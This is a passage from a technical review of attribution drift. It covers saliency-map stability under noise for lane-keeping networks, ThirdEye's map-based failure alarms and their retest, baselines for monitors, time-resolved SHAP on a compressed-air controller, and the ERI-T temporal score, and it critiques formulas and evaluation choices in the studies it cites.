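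In the two SSIM studies from 2024 and 2026, VisualBackProp uses only the convolutional layers, so its maps, like PilotNet's, leave out everything after those layers. In these networks, that includes the internal state. If the same frame arrives once after a straight stretch and once halfway through a bend, the two maps will be identical even though the steering commands may differ.

The recurrent neurons affect the maps indirectly, through training. Farsang and Grosu note that training signals reach the convolutional layers through the recurrent part, so identical convolutional layers learn different features depending on what follows them. Their result therefore means that convolutional layers trained with LRC neurons produce steadier maps. It does not show how the LRC neurons process a noisy image during a drive.

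Those neurons could reduce or increase the effect of noise. A neuron that forgets slowly averages its input over several frames, so noise that differs from frame to frame partly cancels. Razzaq and Zhao attribute NAC's robustness to a similar filtering effect. A network could therefore drive well even though noise badly distorts its maps. It could also drive badly with steady maps if its recurrent part amplified the small remaining differences.

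Both SSIM studies examined the recurrent part separately by correlating each neuron's activity with the car's path or steering. In the 2024 study, the average correlation in summer was 0.66 for the LTC network with NCP wiring and 0.40 for the fully connected CT-RNN. In the 2026 study, the average correlation for the LRC network with separate activation functions was 0.65 in summer and 0.77 in winter. A high correlation means the neurons respond differently in bends and on straights, but it does not show which pixels cause the difference. Neither study reports these correlations under noise.

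An attribution that included memory would have to trace the steering command back through the recurrent neurons. The gradient of the command with respect to the pixels, taken at the network's current internal state, would do this, but it would probably be noisier than VisualBackProp.

### Noise and camera movement

The noise in these tests is heavy, with a variance of 0.1 or 0.2, which is a standard deviation of about 0.32 or 0.45. During training, Farsang and colleagues brightened or darkened images by up to 0.4, which suggests that pixel values run from 0 to 1. If so, the standard deviation is between a third and a half of the full range, well above the level that suits SmoothGrad. A person would still recognise the road, but the two images are probably too far apart to test the local Lipschitz bound.

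The noise is also independent between pixels, so convolutional layers can remove much of it. A filter that averages 25 neighbouring pixels reduces the standard deviation of such noise by a factor of five. When a car hits a bump or enters a bend, neighbouring pixels change together, and averaging them does not cancel the change. A network could therefore pass the noise test and still produce maps that change abruptly whenever the camera moves.

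SSIM compares the two maps position by position, which suits noise tests because noise leaves every object where it was, but camera movement shifts objects between frames. Suppose that in a row of five pixels, only the third is lit in one frame's map and only the fourth in the next. The mean and standard deviation are unchanged, but the correlation is −0.25, so SSIM is −0.25 even if the highlight has followed the same lane marking. The score would fall less with blurrier maps, but similarity scores between successive frames still need to allow for movement.

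### Randomising the weights

High SSIM under noise may mean that the network extracts the same information from the clean and noisy images, as Farsang and colleagues conclude. It may also mean the explainer returns much the same map for a given image whatever the network. VisualBackProp averages all the feature maps in a layer, which smooths out some noise regardless of what the network has learned.

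In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that helps to separate these possibilities. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and recomputes the map after each layer. This removes what the network learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot be explaining it. Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods for image classifiers failed, because their maps stayed nearly the same after the higher layers had random weights.

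For the lane-keeping networks, part of the result follows from how VisualBackProp works. Its calculation does not involve the recurrent neurons, so randomising them would ruin the steering but leave every map unchanged. Randomising the convolutional layers would be more informative. Even untrained filters can respond to edges, and a road image has strong edges at the kerb and the horizon. If random filters also highlighted the kerb and the horizon, the highlights Hasani described would be weaker evidence that the network had learned to use them.

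Randomisation would also give SSIM a baseline. Suppose a trained LRC network scores 0.90 under noise. If the same network scores 0.50 with random convolutional weights, training accounts for much of the stability. If it scores 0.88, the explainer and the layer layout are enough to produce nearly all of it. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 study reports this check, although it would need no further training or driving.

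Researchers could also use the same image pairs to test whether the maps miss changes that affect steering. For each pair, they would run the network on the clean image and on the noisy one, starting from the same internal state each time, and record the difference in steering command alongside the SSIM between the two maps. If the command often changed sharply while SSIM stayed near 1, the maps would be stable partly because they leave out whatever caused the change.

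## Changes between consecutive attribution maps as a warning of driving failure

Stocco and colleagues compared maps from successive moments of a simulated drive, whereas the noise tests compared two maps of the same moment. They used the change between successive maps to predict when the car would leave the road, reasoning that frequently changing maps could be a sign that the network was uncertain. Their tool, ThirdEye, takes gradients of the steering command, so its maps depend on the whole network, including the later layers that VisualBackProp omits. Among the driving studies covered so far, this is the only one that measures the change between consecutive maps and checks it against what then happened to the car.

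### From a map to an alarm

ThirdEye starts with normal driving. It computes a SmoothGrad map for every image in the steering network's training set, averaging over 20 noisy copies of each image at a noise level of 20 per cent. It then reduces each map to a single number in one of three ways. For a map hₜ with N values (one per pixel and colour channel), the scores are

$$A_t=\frac1N\sum_i h_{t,i},\qquad D_t=\frac1N\sum_i\,(h_{t,i}-h_{t-1,i}),\qquad R_t=\frac1N\sum_i\,\bigl(h_{t,i}-V(h_t)_i\bigr)^2$$

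A is the map's average intensity. D is the change since the previous map, which Stocco and colleagues call the heatmap derivative. R is the reconstruction error of V, an autoencoder, which is a network trained to compress each map into two numbers and rebuild the map from them. V is trained only on maps of normal driving, so it should rebuild unfamiliar maps badly.

A single odd frame rarely affects a car's driving, so ThirdEye groups the scores into short, non-overlapping windows and takes the maximum or mean of each. It fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the windowed scores from normal driving and sets a threshold at the distribution's 95th percentile. During a drive, it raises an alarm whenever a window's score exceeds the threshold. The method needs no examples of failure, but by design about one normal window in 20 sets off an alarm.

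The paper is inconsistent about whether a fall or a rise in the score counts as a warning. Its introduction describes alarms that follow a fall, but in the experiments an alarm means the score rose above the threshold. Stocco and colleagues also expected a failing network's maps to be more scattered and less intense. A rise in average intensity can still fit that expectation if a scattered map is dimmer at its peaks but brighter overall.

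### Results for the three scores

A version of DAVE-2 drove the test laps in the Udacity driving simulator. In 51 laps, the network faced conditions absent from its training. Of these, 21 had severe changes of weather and light, and 30 had rain, fog or snow of varying intensity in ordinary daylight. The other 20 laps were sunny, but a mutation tool had built a fault into the network, such as mislabelled training data or a poor dropout rate. Stocco and colleagues had discarded mutated networks that failed consistently. The 71 laps produced 349 failures, two-thirds of them by mutated networks.

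For each failure, they checked whether ThirdEye raised an alarm in a one-second window placed one, two or three seconds beforehand. The car drove at a constant 30 mph, so it covered about 40 metres in three seconds. Recall is the share of failures that an alarm preceded, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The table gives both, in per cent, for the maximum of each window. The last row is for SelfOracle, an earlier monitor by some of the same researchers that applies an autoencoder to the camera images instead of using attribution maps.

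| Score | Severe weather, precision / recall | Milder weather, precision / recall | Mutants, precision / recall | Average, precision / recall | Recall at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average intensity | 39 / 90 | 44 / 78 | 82 / 100 | 55 / 89 | 88 |
| Change between maps | 30 / 100 | 34 / 96 | 69 / 100 | 44 / 99 | 98 |
| Reconstruction error | 27 / 89 | 34 / 98 | 69 / 100 | 44 / 96 | 96 |
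| SelfOracle | 23 / 87 | 23 / 98 | 48 / 74 | 31 / 86 | 75 |

The paper's headline claim, that ThirdEye can predict 98 per cent of failures up to three seconds ahead, matches the change score's result, but 56 per cent of that score's alarms were false. Average intensity, which is calculated from each map separately, missed more failures but gave fewer false alarms. On F3, which combines precision and recall but gives recall much more weight, average intensity scored 83 and the change score 85. Stocco and colleagues found the difference statistically significant but negligible or small, so most of the predictive power was available without comparing maps over time.

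The choice between the mean and the maximum of each window mattered more than the choice of score. The change score's recall fell from 99 per cent with the maximum to 67 per cent with the mean, which suggests that the useful signal was a brief spike. In one example, a mutant missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. The change score spiked a few seconds earlier, while SelfOracle's error rose only once the car was on the grass and the camera image looked unusual.

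One figure in the comparison with SelfOracle looks wrong. The formula is

$$F_3=\frac{10\,PR}{9P+R}$$

where P is precision and R is recall. In severe weather, SelfOracle's precision of 23 per cent and recall of 87 per cent give an F3 of about 68, but the paper's table has 33. Averaging over several conditions could lower the figure, though probably not by so much, and the table has the same F3 values for the maximum and the mean even though the recalls differ. With 68 in place of 33, SelfOracle's overall F3 would rise from 57 to about 69. The change score's lead, which Stocco and colleagues put at 49 per cent, would shrink to about 24 per cent.

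### False alarms and unusual laps

Precision depends on how often the car fails as well as on how good the monitor is. The mutants failed about 11.5 times per lap, and the unmutated network in bad weather failed about 2.3 times. If the change score detected every failure on one test lap and gave five false alarms on one normal lap, its precision over the two laps would be 70 per cent for mutants and 32 per cent for bad weather. These figures are close to those in the table, so precision may be higher for mutants simply because they failed more often.

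A competent network fails far less often. PilotNet drives 500 km between takeovers, which at motorway speed is about 18,000 one-second windows. A monitor that raised an alarm in 5 per cent of normal windows would give about 900 false alarms for each takeover. Stocco and colleagues accept some false alarms because a missed failure is worse, but a driver who heard three a minute would soon ignore them.

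According to the method section, false alarms are counted only on sunny laps driven by the unmutated network. The results section instead describes precision as measured in anomalous conditions, which is hard to reconcile with that. Under the method section's account, a monitor that raised an alarm continuously whenever it was snowing or a mutant was driving would have a recall of 100 per cent and no false alarms, without giving any information about when the car was going to leave the road.

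Stocco and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that recall hardly falls at longer lead times for mutants because these networks are uncertain all the time. In the lap with the missed bend, however, the score spiked shortly before the failure, which is evidence against a continuous alarm, at least in that lap. A better test would be to count alarms during the safe stretches of the same snowy or mutant laps.

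### What the change score measures

The change score subtracts the two maps pixel by pixel and averages the differences with their signs intact. An average of differences is the difference of the averages, so

$$D_t=\frac1N\sum_i h_{t,i}-\frac1N\sum_i h_{t-1,i}=A_t-A_{t-1}$$

As printed, the change score is only the change in average intensity, so it does not show where in the image the change took place.

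If the only bright pixel in a four-pixel map moves from the left edge to the right edge between consecutive frames, the map changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1). The differences are −1, 0, 0 and 1, which sum to zero, so D is 0 even though the highlight has crossed the entire image. The mean absolute difference ignores the signs and gives (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If all four pixels instead brighten from 0.2 to 0.4, both measures give 0.2.

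The interpretation of the 98 per cent result depends on which version the software used. If it averaged absolute differences, the result concerns attribution drift in the ordinary sense, including movement of the highlight. If it used the printed formula, the result shows only that sudden changes in a map's overall intensity tend to come before failures. Under that formula, the lane-keeping network in the first section could score zero even though its map jumps from the left marking to the right-hand kerb.

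The paper gives some reason to think that the software did not use the printed formula throughout. It states that the scores are strictly positive and fits a Gamma distribution to them, which covers only positive values. The printed formula gives signed changes in intensity, which would be negative about half the time in steady driving. Taking the maximum of each window would hide this, because nearly every window contains at least one increase, but taking the mean would not, and Stocco and colleagues report results for both. An absolute value somewhere in the calculation would remove the conflict. Taking it for each pixel before averaging would give the mean absolute difference, while taking it after averaging would give the size of the change in overall intensity, which is still zero for the highlight that crosses the image.

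The team's later documents don't resolve the question. The slides for the conference talk contain the same signed formula, as does *ADS Testing with Attention*, a master's dissertation by co-author Prazeres (2023). The dissertation also explains that the Gamma distribution has non-zero density only for positive numbers. *ASE 2022*, the replication package's README file, names a single script that computes both average intensity and the change score, but gives no formula for either. That script's code would show which quantity produced the published recall.

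Even the absolute version gives 0.5 whether the bright pixel moves one place or three, so it doesn't measure how far the attribution drifts. It is also sensitive to SmoothGrad's random noise, which makes two maps of an unchanged scene differ slightly. Much of this difference cancels across pixels in a signed average, but it keeps an absolute average above zero. Fitting the threshold to normal driving accounts for this offset if it is constant, but not if it rises when gradients become noisier in snow or fog. An alarm in those conditions could then be due partly to the explainer.

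### A retest by two of the same researchers

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, retested the change score on the same three sets of simulations. The earlier studies had used windows of 15 frames to represent one second, but these windows did not always last a second because the simulations ran on different computers at different frame rates. Grewal and colleagues calculated the true frame rate of each simulation, which left 265 failures to predict.

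They compared ThirdEye and SelfOracle against two measures of the network's uncertainty. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the network trained from different random starting weights, and the monitor raises an alarm when their steering commands disagree. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and measures how much the steering command varies. The figures below are averages over the three sets and the three lead times.

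| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, change score | 24 | 88 | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 75 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37 | 92 | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78 | 94 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96 | 94 | 94 |

At three seconds, ThirdEye's recall was 82 per cent, compared with 98 per cent in the original study. In milder weather, its recall was 62 per cent and its precision only 10 per cent. SelfOracle had the better F3 overall, reversing the original ranking.

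Some of SelfOracle's advantage in precision comes from the thresholds. Grewal and colleagues show each monitor at its best threshold, which lets 1 per cent of normal windows trigger an alarm for SelfOracle and 5 per cent for ThirdEye. They chose these thresholds using the same failures they used to compare the monitors, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which first evaluated SelfOracle, reports that it anticipated 77 per cent of failures up to six seconds ahead over 72 simulations, with the same 1 per cent false alarm rate in normal driving.

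ThirdEye kept its lead over SelfOracle on the mutants, with an F3 of 84 against 57. This makes sense because a mutant drives under a sunny sky, and the camera images look normal until the car is in trouble. A monitor that uses only images therefore has little sign of the fault, while the maps come from the faulty network itself. This makes the mutant results the best evidence that the maps contain information about the policy beyond what is in the scene. However, a monitor could also score well on these laps just by recognising that a different network was driving.

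The maps are also slow to compute. Grewal and colleagues found ThirdEye 105 times slower than deep ensembles. If that refers to the ensemble of five, which took 2.5 milliseconds per image, each map took about a quarter of a second on the processor they used. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes about eight images in that time, so a live monitor on similar hardware would have to skip most frames. The scene would then change much more between consecutive maps than it did in the experiment. ThirdEye does have the advantage of working on an existing network without retraining, whereas an ensemble requires several networks.

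### Prediction without explanation

An alarm can work even if the map it uses is a wrong explanation. Suppose someone shuffled the pixels of every map in the same way, so that the score for the lane marking appeared over the sky. The average intensity would stay the same, and so would the change between consecutive maps, whether signed or absolute. Every alarm would sound at the same moment, with the same precision and recall, but anyone who looked at the maps would draw the wrong conclusion about what the car was responding to. High recall for these two scores is therefore not evidence that the highlights are in the right place.

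The alarm works only if the score is statistically linked to later failures. The steepness of the network's response could provide that link. If the steering command becomes unusually sensitive to small changes in the image, gradients grow, the maps change abruptly, and the car may well weave or miss a bend. In that case, the instability in the maps reflects a real property of the policy, and smoothing the maps would remove the warning. Whether such instability is a defect of the explanation is a separate question.

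*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) went further by training a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error on each image from its VisualBackProp map. The researchers deliberately undertrained PilotNet so that there would be enough errors to learn from. Since VisualBackProp omits the later layers, the predictor could learn only which scenes and which patterns of convolutional activity go with large errors. That may be enough for a useful warning, even if the map doesn't explain the steering command.

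### Baselines for a map-based alarm

Even if a signal from inside a network predicts failure, it may be possible to predict that failure without looking inside. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) examined this question for monitors that read a network's internal activations. The study used LaneSegNet, which draws a map of the surrounding lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans the car's path for the next three seconds.

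A monitor's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failing frame a higher risk score than a randomly chosen frame without a failure. Random guessing gets 0.5. On LaneSegNet, a monitor trained on internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.780, but one that used only the lanes the system had drawn reached 0.825. On VAD, where failure meant planning a path more than two metres on average from the human driver's, the internal monitor reached 0.868. A monitor that used the car's own motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding the internal activations to either of these simpler monitors gave no statistically clear improvement.

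When Advani and colleagues also counted collisions as failures, the internal monitor scored 0.844. The simple monitor scored 0.753 using the car's motion and the command, 0.815 using the planned path and the command, and 0.900 using all three. Comparing the internal monitor with only the first two versions would have led to the opposite conclusion, that it was better than the simple monitor.

Predicting errors in the path from the path itself may seem unfair, so Advani and colleagues repeated the test with failures that depended on information the simple monitor did not have. For planned paths that touched the edge of the road, the nearest equivalent to ThirdEye's failures, the simple monitor still scored 0.818 and the internal one 0.780. For paths that came within a metre of another road user, the two scored almost the same, at 0.703 and 0.705.

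The audit tested activations, not attribution maps, in open loop, so its results may not carry over to ThirdEye. But they do suggest a comparison missing from both ThirdEye studies, against a monitor based on the steering command. A car about to leave the road may already be steering jerkily, and a sharp change in the command would probably come with a sharp change in its gradient. The absolute difference between successive commands takes almost no computation, and if it gives the same warnings, there is no need to compute a map.

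A second baseline that takes little compute is the difference between successive camera images. Falling snow changes the image at every frame, and any map computed from the image is likely to change with it. The comparison should also include the average intensity of the attribution maps, which uses the same maps without comparing them over time. The informative test is whether adding the change score to a monitor that already uses these inputs and speed helps it detect more failures at the same false alarm rate.

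Monitors need to be evaluated separately in bends. One failure that Advani and colleagues studied was a planned path heading more than 10° away from the human driver's. A monitor that used only the driving command scored 0.795 on it, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straights. Among sharply curved paths, every monitor was close to chance. A lane-keeping car probably also leaves the road mostly in bends, where its attribution maps change quickly even when it is driving safely. An alarm that sounded in every bend could therefore have high recall, and only a comparison of safe and unsafe passes through the same bend would show whether the maps added information beyond the presence of the bend.

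## Feature attributions along the trajectory of a compressed-air controller

Stocco and colleagues reduced each attribution map to a single number and then tracked that number over time. An industrial controller may have fewer than ten inputs, so an engineer can plot each input's attribution as a curve and compare it with the pressure or flow at the same moment. In December 2025, researchers published such curves for a neural network that controls a factory's air compressors. They used SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for explaining models with Shapley values, and called the analysis time-resolved SHAP.

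### The plant and its controller

The factory makes tools and has three 30 kW compressors, two variable-speed and one fixed-speed. Its tanks and pipes hold about 5 m³ of air. Pressure rises when the compressors deliver more air than the factory uses and falls when they deliver less.

Every five seconds, the policy receives the system pressure, a forecast of demand for the next one, three or five steps, and the current load on each compressor. It returns a setpoint for each compressor, which lower-level controllers carry out. The team trained the policy in a simulator based on measurements from the factory. They used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through trial and error according to a numerical reward. The reward penalised energy use, poor pressure regulation and frequent switching.

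The researchers then tested the policy on the factory's recorded demand. On the day they present, it used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller, kept the average pressure lower and stayed within the upper limit of 8 bar. They did not evaluate it over many days because they mainly wanted to explain it.

### How the team computed the attributions

The team's baseline for its Shapley values was the policy's average output over 1,024 randomly sampled states, known as the background data. In the single-compressor version, for example, pressure had a SHAP value of 0.374, meaning that the pressure reading raised the output by 0.374 above the baseline, on a scale where 1 is the compressor's maximum setpoint.

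With three compressors, the policy has between five and nine inputs. Nine inputs have only 512 subsets, so computing Shapley values without sampling subsets is practical and removes one source of noise. The team also explained the policy's deterministic output rather than a randomly sampled action. For policies that draw their actions from a normal distribution, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) similarly recommends explaining the mean action, because the probability of any exact real-valued action is generally zero.

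The researchers explained the sum of all the setpoints, which can hide changes in individual setpoints. If a higher load reading on one compressor leads the policy to lower that compressor's setpoint by 0.3 and raise another's by 0.3, the sum stays the same, so SHAP attributes no effect to the reading. This may partly explain why the compressor loads had small SHAP values in the study.

Pressure had the largest average SHAP values over 120 test states, usually followed by the first forecast value. Average gradients gave a similar ranking, but in the version with three compressors and a three-step forecast, SHAP ranked the load on the first compressor above the first forecast value and the gradients ranked it below.

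The team also computed SHAP values for a policy trained for only five iterations, and the most important input was the load on the first compressor. They took this as a sign that attributions are meaningful only for a competent policy. But an incompetent policy also depends on its inputs, and SHAP may have described that dependence correctly. The result is mild evidence that the attributions are faithful, since they changed when the policy did.

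### Two sweeps with prescribed inputs

The researchers designed two artificial sequences for the time-resolved analysis, one with varying demand and constant pressure, and the other with constant demand and pressure that followed a wave. They computed SHAP values at every step and plotted them below the changing signal.

In the demand sweep, the forecast inputs had the largest SHAP values while demand was rising and negative values when demand was low. The other inputs contributed little. In the pressure sweep, pressure mattered most while it was rising or falling, and its SHAP values stayed positive. The compressor loads had small, steady values in both sweeps. The researchers concluded that the policy adapts logically to changing inputs and follows physically plausible control principles.

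They describe the sweeps as closed-loop trajectories, but they also say that they held all the other inputs fixed, which makes the sweeps open-loop tests. A closed-loop test could prescribe demand, because in a real plant demand comes from the factory and the controller can't change it, but it couldn't prescribe pressure, which depends on what the compressors deliver. If demand exceeded supply by 0.05 m³ of air per second, measured at atmospheric pressure, the pressure in a 5 m³ system would fall by about 0.05 bar in one five-second step and 0.6 bar in a minute. In the sweeps, the policy's actions had no effect on the pressure.

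The sweeps therefore show how the policy responds to a chosen sequence of inputs, but not which inputs matter in the states that its own actions produce.

The study describes the policy as Markovian, meaning that its action depends only on the current input, yet lists an LSTM layer in the network. If the policy has no memory and only pressure varies during the pressure sweep, a given pressure must produce the same SHAP value whether the pressure is rising or falling. An LSTM that carries its internal state from step to step could produce different values. Comparing the SHAP values at equal pressures on the way up and down would show whether memory affects them.

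### A linear controller whose attributions change sign

Consider a simpler controller with two inputs, the deviation of demand from its average and the pressure error:

$$\text{action}=0.8\times\text{demand deviation}+0.2\times\text{pressure error}$$

Its gradient is (0.8, 0.2) at every step, because the two coefficients never change. For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee derived a simple formula that applies to linear models with independent inputs:

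$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\mathbb E[x_j])$$

The attribution of input j is its coefficient w multiplied by the difference between the input and its background average. Suppose both averages are zero and the pressure error stays at zero while demand falls.

| Demand deviation | Action | Gradient (demand, pressure) | SHAP (demand, pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0) |
| +0.5 | 0.4 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0) |
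| 0 | 0 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | (0.8, 0.2) | (−0.4, 0) |
| −1 | −0.8 | (0.8, 0.2) | (−0.8, 0) |

The controller follows the same rule in every row. Attribution drift is zero for the gradient, but the SHAP value for demand changes sign. Both explainers are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in demand and SHAP measures how far the current demand moves the action from its average.

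This affects how to read the forecast's negative SHAP values in the compressed-air study. In the team's scatter plots, the SHAP value of the first forecast value rises roughly linearly with the forecast, from negative for low forecasts to positive for high ones. In the demand sweep, the sign would therefore change when the forecast fell below the background average, even if the policy responded to demand in the same way throughout. This is an inference from the formula and the scatter plots, and the researchers do not make it.

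The sign of the attributions in the demand sweep is still evidence against one fault. A controller that reduced its output as demand rose would have the opposite pattern, with negative values at high demand. But the close match between the attribution curve and the demand curve is weaker evidence of good control than it looks, because a linear controller with a coefficient of 0.1 would produce a curve of the same shape even if it responded too weakly to maintain the pressure.

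Dividing each SHAP value by the input's distance from its background average removes the effect of the input's own movement. Lundberg and Lee use this ratio, which they call a multiplier, in Deep SHAP, their approximation for neural networks. In the linear example, the ratio is 0.8 in every row except the middle one, where it is undefined. If the ratio changed during a sweep, the policy's response would not be a single straight line. The three-compressor versions should show such changes, because their output jumps at the demand levels where the policy brings in another compressor. A jump in the attribution at one of those levels would accurately reflect the policy.

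The background data determine where the SHAP value changes sign. Suppose the forecast is 60 per cent of its maximum and the coefficient is 0.8. If the background average is 50 per cent, the SHAP value is +0.08, but if the average is 70 per cent, it is −0.08. The compressed-air team drew its background states at random. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, Stobert, Lademann and colleagues (2025) instead sampled theirs from a year of simulated operation under the policy they were explaining. Sampling from operation gives a more realistic baseline, but that baseline changes whenever engineers retrain the policy.

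The pressure sweep fits a linear relationship less well. In the scatter plots, low pressure had positive SHAP values and high pressure had negative ones, yet the values stayed positive throughout the pressure wave. The pressure may have stayed below the background average during the wave, or memory may have changed the response.

Plotting attributions directly below the physical signals makes these discrepancies visible; bar charts of average importance would have hidden them. However, the researchers judged stability by eye and gave no measure of it. They did not report repeating the sweeps with other background samples or separately trained policies, so the curves have no error bars. They compared SHAP with gradients only on averages over random states. Plotting gradients along the demand sweep could have shown whether the policy's response to the forecast changed when the SHAP value changed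 sign.

### Attributions from closed-loop runs

Curves of SHAP values along an episode predate the compressed-air study. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces an example from a 2020 machine-control paper by Y. Wang and colleagues.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) tracked gradients over a simulated flight in which each action did affect the next input. Their network guides an aircraft around a circular no-fly zone in a square 40 nautical miles wide. At each step it turns the aircraft 5° left, turns it 5° right or keeps the current heading, so its actions are discrete, not continuous. The network has six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

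In the sample flight, the gradients for the zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed close to the zone. From step 200, the gradient for the distance from the target was the largest. Mehmeti and colleagues interpreted this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the target.

The zone's coordinates are an awkward basis for that interpretation. In the simulator that Mehmeti and colleagues describe, the centre of the zone is always at (20, 20), so the network could not learn how to respond if the zone moved. It probably avoids the zone using the aircraft's own position. SHAP with background data from the same simulator would give the zone's coordinates a value of zero at every step, because replacing 20 with 20 changes nothing. The gradient varies over time while the SHAP value would stay constant, which is the opposite of what happens to the demand input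 in the linear example.

The gradients also explain the highest reward the network predicts for any of the three actions, not why it chooses one action over the others. If moving the aircraft closer to the target raised all three predictions equally, the gradient would be large but the network would choose the same action.

*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) examines a policy that outputs continuous joint torques for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The paper divides the robot's movement into ten phases and presents attribution heatmaps for each. In phases 6 and 7, for example, torso height strongly influences the torque at the front shin. Grouping steps by phase would let a researcher compare one landing with the next, rather than with the jump before it. However, the attributions come from a simpler model trained to imitate the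 policy, and that model does not fully reproduce the brief torque spikes at impact. The heatmaps could therefore miss a sudden change in how the policy depends on its inputs at that moment.

Stobert and colleagues came close to analysing how feature attributions change over time in a closed-loop industrial controller. Their policy runs a factory's cooling system, with 36 inputs and 13 outputs, and cut simulated energy costs by 15.7 per cent in a year it had not been trained on. They computed SHAP values for each output at every two-minute step of one hot September day, but then combined the 720 steps into summaries of each input's importance. Electricity price and weather ranked among the least influential inputs.

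Averages like these can hide an input that matters only briefly. If the electricity price had a SHAP value of 0.5 for ten minutes and zero for the rest of the day, its daily average would be about 0.003. Stobert and colleagues could have checked for such an episode by plotting the step-by-step SHAP values they already had against the time of day.

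## Scores for how smoothly attributions change over a sequence

A plot of attributions against time can show where a jump occurred, but comparing two explainers over hundreds of runs requires a numerical score. Sengupta and colleagues proposed one in February 2026 as part of their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), and researchers working on video have proposed several others. Nearly all of these scores compare each attribution with the one before it, so they depend on the time between frames and on whether the objects in them have moved.

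### The temporal score

Each of ERI's five components measures how much an explanation changes in response to one thing: small noise in the input, added redundant features, model retraining, a shift in the data, or the passage of time. The component for time is called ERI-T.

Sengupta and colleagues require attributions to vary smoothly when the inputs do, as long as the system stays in a stable operating regime. They expect abrupt changes only when the regime changes or a real event occurs in the signal. For example, a forecast of electricity demand should not switch from depending on temperature to depending on yesterday's demand between 7 pm and 8 pm unless something happened in that hour.

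For a sequence of T inputs, ERI-T is

$$\text{ERI-T}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta_T},\qquad \Delta_T=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} d\bigl(E(x_t),E(x_{t+1})\bigr)$$

Here d is a distance between two attributions, so Δ_T is the average attribution drift. Zero drift gives a score of 1, a drift of 1 gives 0.5, and the score approaches 0 as drift grows. The calculation adds little to the compute the attributions already require and needs only the previous map in memory, so it could run during a drive.

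The ERI-T formula does not account for whether a real event caused the attributions to change. Suppose that drift is 0.01 at 99 steps of a run and 1 at the remaining step. The average drift is 0.0199 and ERI-T is 0.98, whether a lorry pulled out at that step or the explainer produced a bad map. A run without the jump would score 0.99, so the jump barely changes the score, although ThirdEye's alarms seemed to depend on brief spikes of this kind.

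### The proof under smooth inputs

Sengupta and colleagues prove that ERI-T stays high when inputs change slowly. They assume that the Lipschitz bound from the first section holds between successive inputs, with the same constant L at every step:

$$d\bigl(E(x_t),E(x_{t+1})\bigr)\le L\,\lVert x_t-x_{t+1}\rVert$$

Adding these inequalities over the run and dividing by T − 1 shows that the average drift is at most L times the average change in the input. Since 1/(1 + u) falls as u rises, an upper limit on drift gives a lower limit on the score:

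$$\text{ERI-T}\ge\frac{1}{1+L\cdot\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert x_t-x_{t+1}\rVert}$$

If the input changes by 0.1 per step on average and L is 2, the score is at least 0.83.

The proof is correct, but it assumes most of what it concludes. In any finite run where successive inputs differ, the inequality holds if L is set to the largest ratio of attribution change to input change. An erratic explainer might need an L of 200, and the guarantee then falls to 0.05. The result is useful only if someone can establish a small L before the run, and the proof gives no way to do that.

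A second version covers networks with memory. It assumes that attributions change no faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the network's internal state. If Δₜ is the distance the state moves at step t, then

$$\Delta_t\le L_h\,\Delta_{t-1}+L_x\,\lVert x_{t+1}-x_t\rVert$$

where L_h and L_x limit how strongly the next state responds to the previous state and to the input. Suppose L_h is 0.5, L_x is 1, and the input changes once by 1 and then stays still. The state may move by up to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. A policy with memory can therefore have changing attributions for several steps after the scene has stopped changing, and the guarantee allows for this. If L_h is above 1, the permitted movement grows at every step and the guarantee soon becomes worthless.

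The paper also claims an upper limit on ERI-T for networks that respond strongly to their inputs, which would mean that these networks cannot score high on fast-changing scenes. The proof does not establish this, because it compares the network's next state with the state it would have reached had the input stayed the same, not with its actual previous state. For example, a network's next state could be the new input minus the old state. If its state is 1 and the input changes from 0 to 2, its next state is 2 − 1 = 1, the same as before.

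### Why the score cannot be negative

ERI-T is always above 0 and at most 1, because a distance is never negative and 1 + Δ_T is therefore at least 1. The paper's appendix describes "low or negative values" of ERI-T as a sign of erratic attributions, but the score cannot be negative.

The remark is probably left over from an earlier definition. In several other places, the appendix defines the index as 1 minus the drift, which becomes negative when drift exceeds 1. The published scores use the newer formula, 1/(1 + drift). For example, one explainer has a reported drift of 3.8741 and an ERI-T of 0.2052, which is 1/4.8741. The older formula would have given −2.87. At low drift, the two formulas give almost the same score (0.952 and 0.95 for a drift of 0.05), so a mix-up could easily go unnoticed.

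### The benchmark and its temporal results

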